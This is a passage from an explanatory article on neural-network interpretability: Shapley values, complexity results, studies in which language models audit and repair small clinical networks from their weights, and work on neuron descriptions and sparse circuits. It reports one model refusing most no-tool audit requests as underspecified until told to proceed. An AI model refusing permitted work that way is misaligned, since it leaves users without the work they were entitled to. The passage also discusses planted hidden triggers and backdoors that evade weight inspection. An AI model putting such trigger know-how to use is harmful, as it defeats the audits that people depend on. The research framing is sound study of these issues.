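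The values for the decision add up to 7/16, which is 1 minus the fraction of combinations that trigger the alarm (9/16). They are the same for all three sets of weights that produce those nine alarms, because they depend only on the decisions. The values for the score differ from set to set.

The normal pulse is the most contentious entry in the table. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls an input relevant to a decision only if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, so the pulse would be irrelevant. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that giving irrelevant inputs non-zero values leads people to analyse the wrong things, and concludes that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" as explanations.

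That seems too strong for this case. If we knew only that the patient had low blood pressure, the alarm would sound for 7 of the 8 possible combinations of the other signs. If we then learned that her pulse was normal, it would sound for 3 of the remaining 4. The −0.03 correctly reflects that a normal pulse makes an alarm slightly less likely when we don't know the other signs, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which signs were needed to trigger the alarm.

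Sufficient reasons also have a limitation, because they must hold for every combination of the other signs, including combinations that almost never occur. If nearly all patients with low blood pressure also had a fast pulse, low blood pressure would trigger the alarm almost every time, but it would still not be a sufficient reason by itself.

### When almost certain is enough

Sufficient reasons can also be very long, because they must guarantee the decision for every combination of the other inputs. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a unit with 1,000 inputs, one with weight 1,000 and the rest with weight 1, and a threshold of 1,250. If every input is 1, any sufficient reason must include the heavy input and 250 others. But if each of the others is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the heavy input alone makes the unit fire with a probability of at least 0.999999. They argue it is then fair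 to say the unit fired "because" of that one input.

This depends strongly on the assumption about the other inputs. If each were 1 only a fifth of the time, about 200 would be active on average. The unit would need 250 active, so the heavy input alone would make it fire in fewer than one case in a thousand.

Finding the shortest reason that holds with an exact probability is computationally hard even for one linear unit. Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting the target probability vary slightly, because a rejected loan applicant would hardly care whether an explanation held for 95% of similar applicants or for 94.9997%. Their method picks a random target from a narrow range around 95%, so it is unlikely to choose a value that is hard to decide. It then adds inputs, starting with those that most strongly support the decision, and uses random samples to estimate when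 it has reached the target. The running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs.

### What stays hard for one unit

Exact probabilities are hard to compute because they require counting the input combinations that make a unit fire. Listing the alarm's 16 combinations shows that it sounds for 9 of them, but a unit with 100 inputs has about 10³⁰ combinations, too many to list. Barceló and colleagues proved that this counting problem is #P-complete, so a fast method for it would also give a fast way to count the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. Few computer scientists expect such a method to exist.

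The proof relies on very large weights. With small whole-number weights, a computer can go through the inputs one by one and keep a tally of how many combinations give each total. The alarm has only nine totals, from 0 to 8, and 100 inputs with weights of up to 10 have at most 1,001. If the weights have dozens of digits, nearly every combination can have its own total, which makes the tally about as long as a list of all the combinations.

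Barceló and colleagues also show that a good approximation is always fast to compute for a single unit. To estimate only the share of combinations that make the unit fire, about 18,500 random combinations are enough to get within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many inputs there are.

Computing Shapley values for the decision is as hard as counting, because the count can be recovered from their sum. For the patient they add up to 7/16, so the alarm sounds for 1 − 7/16 = 9/16 of the combinations, or 9 of 16. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found the same contrast for a broader class of models, which pass each input through its own curve before adding the results. When each input has only a few possible values, computing Shapley values is fast for such a model's score but #P-complete for its yes/no decision. Exact Shapley values can also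 be intractable for a model with a sigmoid output, as Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* for logistic regression, even when the inputs are independent.

It can also be hard to tell whether an input ever matters. A fast pulse changes the alarm's decision only if the other signs add up to exactly 3, which happens when low blood pressure is the only other sign. With many inputs and large weights, someone would have to search a vast number of totals for one just below the threshold. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), Bassan and colleagues prove that this problem is coNP-complete, as hard as checking an extracted rule in a ReLU network. They also prove that it is hard to check whether a set of inputs settles the decision in every case, though checking it for one patient takes a single addition.

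### Two units and a vote

In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) asked what happens to these problems when several models vote. They define the group as outputting 1 if at least half of its members do, so with two units a single vote for 1 is enough.

Their main proof uses two units, one that fires on low scores and one that fires on high scores. With the alarm's weights, for example, the first fires when the score is at most 3.5 and the second when it is at least 4.5. Scores are whole numbers, so exactly one unit fires for any score except 4, when neither does. A patient with none of the four signs scores 0, so the first unit fires and the group sounds the alarm. It would do so whatever signs she had, unless some combination of weights added up to exactly 4. Two combinations do: low blood pressure with a fast pulse, and age with confusion.

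In general, this is the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to a given target. It is NP-complete, so a method that could always check sufficient reasons for two voting units quickly would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems with no known fast solution. The simple method for one unit fails here because it needs each input to have a least favourable value. With opposed units, no such value exists, since adding a sign pushes one unit towards firing and the other away from it.

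The construction doesn't need the tie rule. If we add a third unit that always fires, an ordinary majority of two out of three gives the same result. The vote is itself a linear threshold unit with equal weights, so the whole group is a very small neural network. With two inputs of weight 1 and a target of 1, the group computes "both or neither", which no single unit can compute.

The next table shows where each problem becomes intractable. "Fast" means that the time needed grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

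| Question about one decision or model | One unit | Intractable from |
|---|---|---|
| Does this set of inputs settle the decision? | fast | two units |
| How few changes would reverse the decision? | fast | two units |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | fast | two units, with a stronger result for five |
| How many combinations make the model fire? | fast with small weights | one unit with large weights |
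| What are the decision's Shapley values? | fast with small weights | one unit with large weights |

With two or more units, the smallest sufficient reason is hard to find because the empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when no combination adds up to the target. For five units, Bassan and colleagues prove that the problem belongs to a class that most researchers believe is even harder. Solving it means choosing a few inputs so that no combination of the rest can add up to the target, and each choice requires its own subset-sum check. Even if every subset-sum question could be answered instantly, the problem would probably still take a long time to solve. The construction keeps the two opposed units and adds three more: one that fires when enough signs from a given list are present, one that always fires, and one that fires only for the exact case under examination.

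For decision trees, which apply a series of yes/no questions, finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even with a single tree, but the other four problems are manageable for any fixed number of trees. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter, and warn against adding even a few linear models.

### Hard in the worst case

These results show that no method is likely to be fast for every model, but they don't show how often the hard cases occur. The proof for two units needs large weights, because a computer can solve subset-sum problems with small numbers by tallying totals. A computer could likewise tally pairs of totals for two hospital scores that vote together, if their weights were small whole numbers. This stops working as the number of units grows, and Bassan and colleagues prove that counting and computing Shapley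 values stay hard for large groups even when all the weights are small.

The number of inputs also matters. A model with 20 yes/no inputs has about a million input combinations, and an ordinary computer can check them all almost instantly, however many units vote. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis focuses on the worst case, and suggest that future work look for the features that make a model hard to explain in practice.

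They also don't claim that computational difficulty measures how hard a model is for people to understand. A computer can find the 251-input reason for the 1,000-input unit almost instantly, but few people would read through all 251 inputs.

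## A radiotherapy planning network read from its weights

Few people would read through hundreds of weights, but a language model can. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, tested whether Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, could find and fix mistakes in small networks that screen requests for radiotherapy. They gave it each network's weights as text, along with the rules the network should follow. They had planted the mistakes, so they could check every answer.

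Hospitals normally check such a network by running it on cases with known answers. This can miss a shortcut, a rule that gives correct answers on the training data and similar test cases but fails on others. The weights contain the shortcut, so a reader could in principle find it there.

### Four rules for a planning request

A planning request sets dose goals for a patient's tumour and the organs around it. Each network receives eight numbers describing one request for a patient with head and neck cancer. Its output determines whether the request goes straight to automated planning or to a physicist. A request should go to a physicist if at least one of four rules applies. Doses are in gray (Gy) and volumes in cubic centimetres (cc).

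| Rule | The request goes to a physicist if |
|---|---|
| A | the minimum dose for the target is above the cap on its hottest spot |
| B | more than 0.1 cc of the jawbone has to receive the target's dose, and that dose is above the jaw's limit |
| C | the limit for the spinal cord is below the lowest dose achievable for this patient's anatomy |
| D | a goal names a structure that is missing from the patient's file |

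Rule B is the most complicated. Up to 5% of the target may receive less than the minimum dose, but any jawbone inside the target beyond that allowance has to receive the full minimum dose. In Nusrat and Nusrat's example, the target needs 66.5 Gy and the jaw has a limit of 53.1 Gy, so no plan can meet both goals if 7.8 cc of the jaw has to receive the target's dose.

A single linear threshold unit could apply rule A, C or D, because each compares one weighted sum with a threshold. Rule B needs several units, because two separate conditions must both hold. The main networks have two layers of 16 ReLU units, followed by an output that sends the request to a physicist if its score is positive. They have 433 weights and biases each, and Nusrat and Nusrat also trained four larger networks with up to 4,801.

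### How the flaws got in

The main experiment used 21 networks, three for each of seven conditions. For twelve of them, no request in the training data broke one particular rule alone. To hide rule B, for example, Nusrat and Nusrat had every training request that broke rule B also break rule A. A network can then get every training request right by checking only rule A, and nothing in training pushes it to use the information about the jaw. When requests broke only the hidden rule, networks with a hidden rule A, B or C missed at least 98% of them. Rule D was harder to hide, and those networks missed 54% to 68%.

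Three more networks learned an outdated version of rule C, which sent a request to a physicist only if the cord limit was more than 3 Gy below the achievable dose. Another three had a hidden trigger. Their training data labelled requests with a missing structure as fine for automated planning if the target's volume was between 212 and 216 cc. The last three had no planted flaw, and two healthy networks from a pilot study brought that group to five.

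Opus 5.5 had no data and could not run code, so it had to do all its arithmetic in its written reasoning. Nusrat and Nusrat told it to give a verdict immediately if it had not answered after 45 minutes or had reached its output limit twice. They report these forced verdicts separately.

### From a bias to a dose

The shifted cord threshold is the easiest flaw to see in the numbers. Let F be the lowest achievable cord dose (the cord floor) and L the cord limit, both in Gy. The network subtracts 50 from each dose and divides by 10 before using it. Suppose one unit in the first layer gives the scaled floor a weight of w and the scaled limit a weight of −w. Its weighted sum is

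w(F − 50)/10 − w(L − 50)/10 + b = w(F − L)/10 + b.

The unit switches on when this sum is above zero, or when F − L is greater than −10b/w. With w = 2 and b = −0.6, the threshold is 6/2 = 3 Gy, the size of the planted error. For a patient with a floor of 44 Gy and a limit of 42 Gy, the sum is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the unit stays off, although rule C requires a physicist. With a floor of 46 Gy and the same limit, the sum is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the unit switches on.

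Doubling both w and b leaves the switching point at 3 Gy. The size of a single weight can be arbitrary, as the bedside alarm showed, but the ratio of bias to weight gives a dose that a physicist can compare with the protocol. The formula also shows a possible repair, since changing b from −0.6 to 0 moves the switching point to 0 Gy without changing any weight.

Nusrat and Nusrat calculated this point for the units that compare the two cord doses. In the three networks with the shifted threshold, the earliest such unit switched on at 2.5 to 2.7 Gy. In every other network with such a unit, the earliest switched on at 0.03 Gy or less. The values are probably a little below 3 Gy because a ReLU's output grows gradually from zero, so the final score becomes positive only past the switching point. Opus 5.5 did the same calculation in its answers and put the shift at about 3 Gy in all three networks.

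### Why an ignored rule leaves weak weights

A hidden rule shows up differently. Training strengthens weights that reduce errors, and in these networks it also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If a network can get the right answers without an input, that input's weights tend to shrink toward zero.

Nusrat and Nusrat measured this with the column norm, the square root of the sum of an input's squared weights across the first layer. For example, if each of the 16 weights on the hot-spot cap were 0.05 or −0.05, its column norm would be 0.2. If each were 1 or −1, it would be 4. For each network, they picked the rule whose inputs had the smallest average norm. This identified the hidden rule in all 20 networks that had one, including those from the pilot study and the larger networks.

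As with age in years or decades, the comparison makes sense only because the network's scaling had already put the inputs on similar ranges.

Column norms revealed none of the three shifted thresholds, because those networks use the cord doses as much as an unflawed network does and only the switching point is wrong. Column norms also can't show that a network has no flaw, since some rule always has the smallest norm. Nusrat and Nusrat chose both statistics knowing which flaws they had planted, whereas Opus 5.5 had to work out what to look for.

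### Finding flaws and clearing healthy networks

Opus 5.5 correctly diagnosed 16 of the 18 flawed networks. A diagnosis counted as correct only if the requests it described went wrong and included at least half of the failures caused by the planted flaw. The table also gives results from black-box testing, in which Opus 5.5 saw no weights but could send the network up to 150 requests and see the scores it returned.

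| Condition | Correct from the weights | Correct from black-box testing | Correct from a weight statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| one rule hidden | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 |
| cord threshold shifted by 3 Gy | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| healthy | 2 of 5, plus 1 forced | 1 of 1 | not applicable |

To check whether Opus 5.5 could have guessed some of these flaws from the rules alone, Nusrat and Nusrat gave it the same instructions three times without any weights. Each time it named rule B as the most likely problem, but it predicted that the network would send too many jaw cases to a physicist, whereas the flawed networks sent too few. With the weights, it got the direction of the error right and identified the hidden rule in all nine networks where that rule was A, C or D. Guessing the same rule every time would have been right for at most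 three of those nine.

The results for healthy networks are much weaker. Opus 5.5 cleared two of the five without being forced to give a verdict, one after 16 minutes and the other after 38. It cleared a third only when forced, and called that verdict tentative. It raised a false alarm on the fourth, also when forced, and never reached a verdict on the fifth. The conditions were not quite equal, because the model's safety filter interrupted five of the eight audits of healthy networks, compared with one of the 23 audits of networks with a hidden rule or a shifted threshold.

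But showing that a network has no flaws is also harder than finding one, because it means ruling out every kind of wrong answer. Wurm's proof about extracted rules concerns the same difficulty, although a network with 433 parameters may be small enough for exact methods. Nusrat and Nusrat did not test formal verification, which either proves that a network follows the rules or finds a counterexample, but they expect it to do better at this size.

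An audit can also find one flaw and miss another. All four pilot networks had a hidden rule B, which Opus 5.5 found. The networks also sent to automated planning about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing structure. Nusrat and Nusrat had not planted this flaw, and Opus 5.5 did not report it.

Hidden triggers may remain undetectable to anyone reading the weights. Nusrat and Nusrat cite earlier proofs that someone can build a trigger that no efficient inspection of the weights will reveal. Their own triggers took a form they had not designed, because the networks did not learn the 212 to 216 cc window cleanly. Nearly all of one network's errors occurred when no part of the jaw was inside the target.

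### Small repairs with large weights

Opus 5.5 repaired all 16 networks that it had diagnosed correctly, changing a median of 3 parameters per network. To fix the shifted thresholds, it changed only the biases of one to three units, consistent with the formula. To restore rule B in the pilot networks, it made two first-layer units that were almost never active each respond to two inputs. A second-layer unit then switched on only when both of the rule's conditions held. Fourteen of the 16 repairs introduced no new errors among about 420,000 test requests, and the other two introduced 2 and 18.

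Training the flawed networks further on 200,000 correctly labelled requests also fixed all of them, in about three seconds each. But it changed nearly every parameter, so a physicist would have to treat each retrained network as a new one, whereas they could check the three numbers changed by the smaller repair by hand. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that the three-number repair still needs testing too.

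Some of the repairs failed in 16-bit arithmetic, which computers often use to run networks. Opus 5.5 wrote weights as large as 20 million, probably because a ReLU needs a steep slope to act like a sharp yes/no test, but a common 16-bit format can't represent numbers above 65,504. All eight edits with weights of 100,000 or more failed. In seven of them, the score became undefined, so the network sent every request to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist.

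Wrong diagnoses also led to harmful edits, even though the edits changed only one or two parameters. After the false alarm on a healthy network, Opus 5.5 changed two parameters and made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. After it was forced to diagnose a network with a hidden trigger and got the diagnosis wrong, it changed one parameter and made 1,181 correct decisions wrong, all on requests that should have gone to a physicist.

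Opus 5.5 also explained which units implemented each rule, but nobody switched those units off to test whether the explanations were correct. Nusrat and Nusrat did not ask physicists to judge them either, so it is unclear how much the explanations would help someone who can't read the weights directly.

### Testing was faster

Running the networks was a better way to find these flaws than reading them. Nusrat and Nusrat wrote the four rules as a program and compared its decisions with those of all 21 networks on about 400,000 requests. The comparison took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from every healthy one. Even outside the trigger window, the networks with triggers made 354 to 473 errors, compared with at most 3 for the healthy ones.

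Such a program could replace the networks. The small networks stand in for models whose intended behaviour nobody can write down so exactly, such as those that outline organs on a scan. Those models could not be compared with exact rules, but they also have millions of weights, too many to print in a prompt.

### The Takehi report and its critics

The idea of auditing networks this way came from a 2 November 2026 blog post by Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab, who called it weight-space programming. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised from a network's weights that the network had learned to play the video game Pong. Astra also edited a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. According to a Russian news report, *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026),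 the edit mainly stopped Qwen from repeating itself until it ran out of space. The same approach did not significantly improve another small model that rarely had this problem.

Liu and Yang (2026) summarise the objections in *Computation, not weight access*. Honnibal complained that the post conflated reading a small network without tools with analysing a larger one by writing and running code. Goedecke argued that simple inspection could match the results on small networks, and Toledo argued that the maths score started from a weak baseline. Singh found that raw weights helped little in predicting what an edit would do. However, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute reproduced the game-recognition result and found that accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the weights, so the models were evidently using the weights. Willison (2026) reports that a much smaller model running on his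 laptop could also interpret weights in one of the post's examples.

### Reading or calculating

Liu and Yang tested the two abilities separately. They trained networks to predict whether simulated patients with bleeding from a burst brain aneurysm would die within a month. For most of the networks, they planted a relationship in laboratory values with no medical meaning, so that Astra could not guess it from medical knowledge. The relationship was either a threshold, where risk rose when one value exceeded 6, or an interaction, where risk rose only if two values were both high. Other researchers had asked language models to flag medically implausible effects in additive models.

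Astra had to write a simpler formula that reproduced the network's predictions. A run succeeded if the planted effect appeared in the formula with the right direction and at least half its actual size. In some runs Astra had the weights but no tools. In others it had a calculator that could run short programs, along with either the weights or only the network's predictions. Dashes mark combinations that Liu and Yang did not test.

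| Weights in the network | Weights, no tools | Weights and calculator | Predictions and calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 2,817 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

With the calculator, Astra succeeded in all 39 runs and raised no false alarm in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. Without tools, repeated runs on the same network often gave very different answers. In the network with 3,457 weights, the interaction's effect in Astra's formula ranged from zero to 2.4 times its true size.

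In its failed answers, Astra could not carry out all the calculations it had planned, so it worked out how the prediction changed near one average patient and extended that change as a straight line. The formula that generated the interaction shows why this fails. When both laboratory values are 5, the middle of their range, the log-odds initially rise at a rate of 0.4 per unit as either one increases. A straight line at that rate would add 4 as one value went from 0 to 10, but the actual increase is only 0.8. A linear formula also adds the two effects separately, so it cannot contain an interaction.

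Astra was still reading the function that the weights compute, at least in the smallest networks. Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units of two networks with 105 weights and flipped the signs of the weights into and out of half of those units, which left every prediction unchanged. Astra found the same relationships at almost the same strengths.

Whether Astra attempted a task also depended on its instructions. When Liu and Yang asked it to audit or repair a network without tools, it declined in 17 of 21 runs, often because the request left something undefined. They then added a paragraph telling it to choose the most defensible interpretation and continue, and there were no such refusals in 24 further runs. A refusal under one set of instructions is therefore poor evidence that a model can't do the task.

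The most realistic test involved a bias in the training labels. Liu and Yang had under-recorded deaths among women farmers over 65, as could happen if families take dying patients home. The network then underestimated this group's log-odds of death by 1.6, which makes the odds about five times too low. Astra found the group and placed the age boundary correctly in all six runs where it had a calculator, including three where it didn't have the weights. A scripted search with no language model also found the group in under a second, but it put the boundary at 70. Liu and Yang had designed that search knowing what kind of group to look for.

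Astra read the weights accurately but still reported noise. In networks with nothing planted, it listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships per run. These relationships were present in the networks but not in the process that generated the patients. Three networks trained on resampled versions of the same data shared some of them, so comparing the networks would not have exposed those as false.

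### Why the studies differ on black-box testing

Liu and Yang found that access to the weights made no measurable difference once Astra had a calculator. They write that black-box testing did worse than weight reading in the study by Nusrat and Nusrat, and attribute this to the limited number of requests and lack of tools in the black-box tests. But Nusrat and Nusrat's detection figures don't show black-box testing doing worse. It found every hidden rule and shifted threshold it was tried on, in two to three minutes, while weight reading took up to tens of minutes. Both methods found one trigger in three.

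Black-box testing gave less precise descriptions than weight reading. Nusrat and Nusrat confirmed 5 of the 11 claims from black-box testing about where a network went wrong and judged another 5 partly right. They confirmed 32 of the 38 claims from weight reading. When black-box testing found a trigger, the range of volumes it gave was 4.5 times too wide.

A limit of 150 requests makes such imprecision likely. The trigger window covers 4 cc of a 320 cc range, or 1.25%. If Opus 5.5 used 50 requests to test missing structures, choosing target volumes at random, it would miss the window about half the time. A program that sent 10,000 such requests would hit it about 125 times. Astra's calculator allowed searches on that scale. Astra also needed them more, because it had no list of rules to test against, while Opus 5.5 knew the four rules and could aim its requests at each one.

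The studies are compatible because a few well-chosen requests can show that a written rule has been broken, while mapping an unknown relationship takes many more. Liu and Yang planted no narrow triggers, so their results don't show that a calculator would reliably find them.

Repairing the network still requires the weights, and it was Astra's weakest task. Liu and Yang asked it to raise the log-odds for the women farmers by exactly 1.6 and leave everyone else's unchanged. The network's output varies smoothly with age and cannot jump at 65, so Astra minimised the largest error for any patient by adding 0.8 to everyone's log-odds. When given a tolerance and a calculator, Astra raised the group's log-odds by about 1.5 but changed other patients' by 0.2 on average. A short script ran in 0.2 seconds, came slightly closer to the target, and changed other patients' log-odds by 0.13.

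## Neurons in large networks, whose inputs have no names

The inputs to the radiotherapy and aneurysm networks were named quantities, such as a dose or a patient's age, so each first-layer weight applied to something a doctor could look up. Most units in a large network instead receive the outputs of other units. A weight of 0.8 on the output of unit 312 is as exact as the bedside alarm's weight of 2 on confusion, but a reader can't interpret it without knowing what makes unit 312 fire.

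Tracing the weights back to the original inputs doesn't solve this. If every unit only added up its weighted inputs, we could multiply the weights along each path and sum the products to get a single weight per pixel or word. But units also apply a threshold or a ReLU to the sum, so the effect of one pixel depends on the others.

### Six concepts in four units

Unit 312 may not have a single meaning. Suppose a layer of four units must represent six concepts, and each concept activates a different pair of units.

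| Concept in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| violin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| bridge | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bread | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ship | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Unit 1 fires for snow, dogs and violins. Researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated concepts polysemantic. A unit in the next layer can still detect snow, with weights of 0.8 on units 1 and 2 and a threshold of 1.2. Snow activates both units and gives a score of 1.6, while a dog activates only unit 1 and gives 0.8. Someone who looked up unit 1 to interpret the first weight would wrongly conclude that the detector also responds to dogs and violins.

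The code breaks down when concepts appear together. A dog and a loaf of bread together turn on all four units, so the snow detector fires without any snow. This kind of error affects about 1 in 2,500 images without snow if each concept appears independently in 1% of images, but 9 in 16 if each appears in half. Sharing units therefore works well for rare concepts, and most concepts are absent from most images. With 100 units, pairs alone could represent 4,950 concepts if very few were present at once.

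This packing is called superposition. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe it as the idea that an ordinary network approximates a much larger, sparser one whose computations are not tangled together. They treat it as a hypothesis about why neurons are hard to read, and credit it to Elhage and colleagues (2022).

### Describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts

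*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a real neuron much like unit 1. In ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, neuron 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. Earlier methods missed the weaker response because they labelled neurons by the images that activated them most.

Those top images account for little of what a neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron to zero in turn and measured how the network's accuracy and loss (its training error) changed on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 100 images with the highest activations accounted for 1.5% of a neuron's total effect, and the top tenth of images accounted for 31%.

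They proposed describing a neuron over its whole range with a short weighted sum:

s(x) = w₁P(c₁|x) + … + wₖP(cₖ|x).

P(c|x) is the probability that a person would see concept c in image x, and s(x) is the predicted activation. The probabilities come from either human labels or SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The SigLIP version chooses from 8,438 concepts.

To find the weights, the method first fits a regression from all the concepts to the neuron's activations, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then builds a shorter list, at each step trying the ten unused concepts with the largest weights and adding the one that improves the prediction most. It stops at ten concepts, or when no addition raises the correlation with the real activations by at least 0.02. The final weights come from a new regression on the chosen concepts alone. For ResNet-50,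 the SigLIP descriptions average 4.7 concepts.

Suppose a description is 3 × snow + 1 × dog. For a photograph with a 0.9 probability of snow and a 0.1 probability of a dog, the predicted activation is 2.8. For a photograph of a dog indoors, with a probability of 0 for snow and 0.9 for a dog, it is 0.9.

Oikarinen and Weng scored descriptions by forward simulation, with a computer in place of the person. A second SigLIP model estimated which concepts were present in 10,000 new images, and the formula turned these estimates into predicted activations. The correlation score compares the predictions with the real activations. The ablation score measures what happens to the network when the predictions replace the neuron's output. A score of 1 means that nothing changes, and 0 means that the predictions work no better than using the neuron's average. The table shows the results for a late layer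 of ResNet-50. The first three methods give each neuron a single label or phrase.

| Method | Correlation score | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| weighted sum, human labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| weighted sum, SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 |

The weighted sums do clearly better, though they use four or five concepts while the others use one. Some of SigLIP's lead comes from being judged by a related model. With a judge from another family, its correlation fell to 0.30, still well ahead of 0.17 for CLIP-Dissect. Even a correlation of 0.38 leaves about 86% of the variation in a neuron's activation unexplained. Oikarinen and Weng believe much of this is because many neurons have no simple explanation.

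### The description is not the wiring

The 3 on snow in the invented description summarises when the neuron fires, whereas the neuron's incoming weights multiply the outputs of the previous layer. Changing a bias from −0.6 to 0 could repair a rule in the radiotherapy networks, but nobody can stop this neuron from responding to snow by changing the 3 to 0, because the network has no such parameter.

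The description's weights also depend on which concepts are on the list. If "snow" were left off, much of its weight would probably move to "ski", just as vaccination can stand in for frailty in a flu model.

Descriptions could still help someone read the next layer. If input 312 is roughly 3 × snow + 1 × dog, then 0.8 times input 312 is roughly 2.4 × snow + 0.8 × dog. But at a correlation of 0.38, the description misses most of the input's variation, and a neuron with hundreds of inputs adds up hundreds of these errors.

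### Scores that favour the wrong description

The reliability of a neuron's description depends on the measure used to select it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 18 such measures into one mathematical framework and tests whether they can detect descriptions that are obviously too broad or too narrow.

Their introductory example is a neuron that fires only for pets. Its inputs are images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of activating images that contain the concept. Precision is the share of images containing the concept that activate the neuron. Intersection over union is the number of images that both contain the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

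| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall doesn't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and precision doesn't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". The sanity checks test for these failures more generally. One randomly deletes half of the correct concept's labels, which makes the description too narrow. The other adds random labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues required the score to drop by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both real and idealised.

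Only five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1-score, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the others failed because they handle rare concepts badly. Suppose a neuron fires for exactly the 10 images in 10,000 that show a violin. If we delete five of the ten violin labels, plain accuracy drops only from 100% to 99.95%, because the labels and the neuron still agree on the 9,990 images without a violin. Intersection over union drops from 1 to 0.5.

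Recall's failure matters most in practice, because researchers very often check a description by showing people a neuron's top images and asking whether the description fits. "Animal" fits every top image of a pet neuron. Another common shortcut, especially for language models, is to calculate the correlation on a sample of half top examples and half random ones. Correlation then fails the check for broad descriptions. If the violin description also covered ten images without violins, 25 random images would include one of those ten only about one time in forty.

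Passing both checks is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passed, but it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. In a further test on neurons whose function was already known, correlation was best at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones, scoring 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for recall. All these measures concern when a neuron fires, so a description could get a perfect score without revealing anything about the neuron's incoming weights.

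### Training with few weights

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, changed training to make the weights themselves easier to read. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict the next token (a word or piece of text) in Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the course of training. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. When each neuron has only a few connections, the network can't easily spread a concept over many units.

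For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the circuit, the small part of the network that performs the task. They trained a program to find which units they could freeze at their average value while the rest still did the task well. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early layer, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The sign of that value determines which mark the model predicts. A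 reader can follow this circuit's weights from named inputs to a named output.

A second circuit decides whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and applies a threshold. The average falls as the list gets longer, so two open brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, less than a single bracket gives among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did, even with all its units active. Long nested lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting the error in advance is good evidence that they had understood the circuit.

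Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and making a model of fixed size sparser worsens its predictions. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Interpreting them is also slow. Each of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day.

### Whether the circuits are really there

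A circuit can perform a task without being what the full model uses. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with simple stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing correctly between "he" and "she".

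Another task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, where choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name also works. One full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have relied on that shortcut. Many of the circuits extracted from it were almost always wrong on those sentences. As in the radiotherapy networks with a hidden rule, the right rule and the shortcut fit the examples equally well, but here the fault was in the explanation, not the model. Drori blames the method of extracting circuits and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

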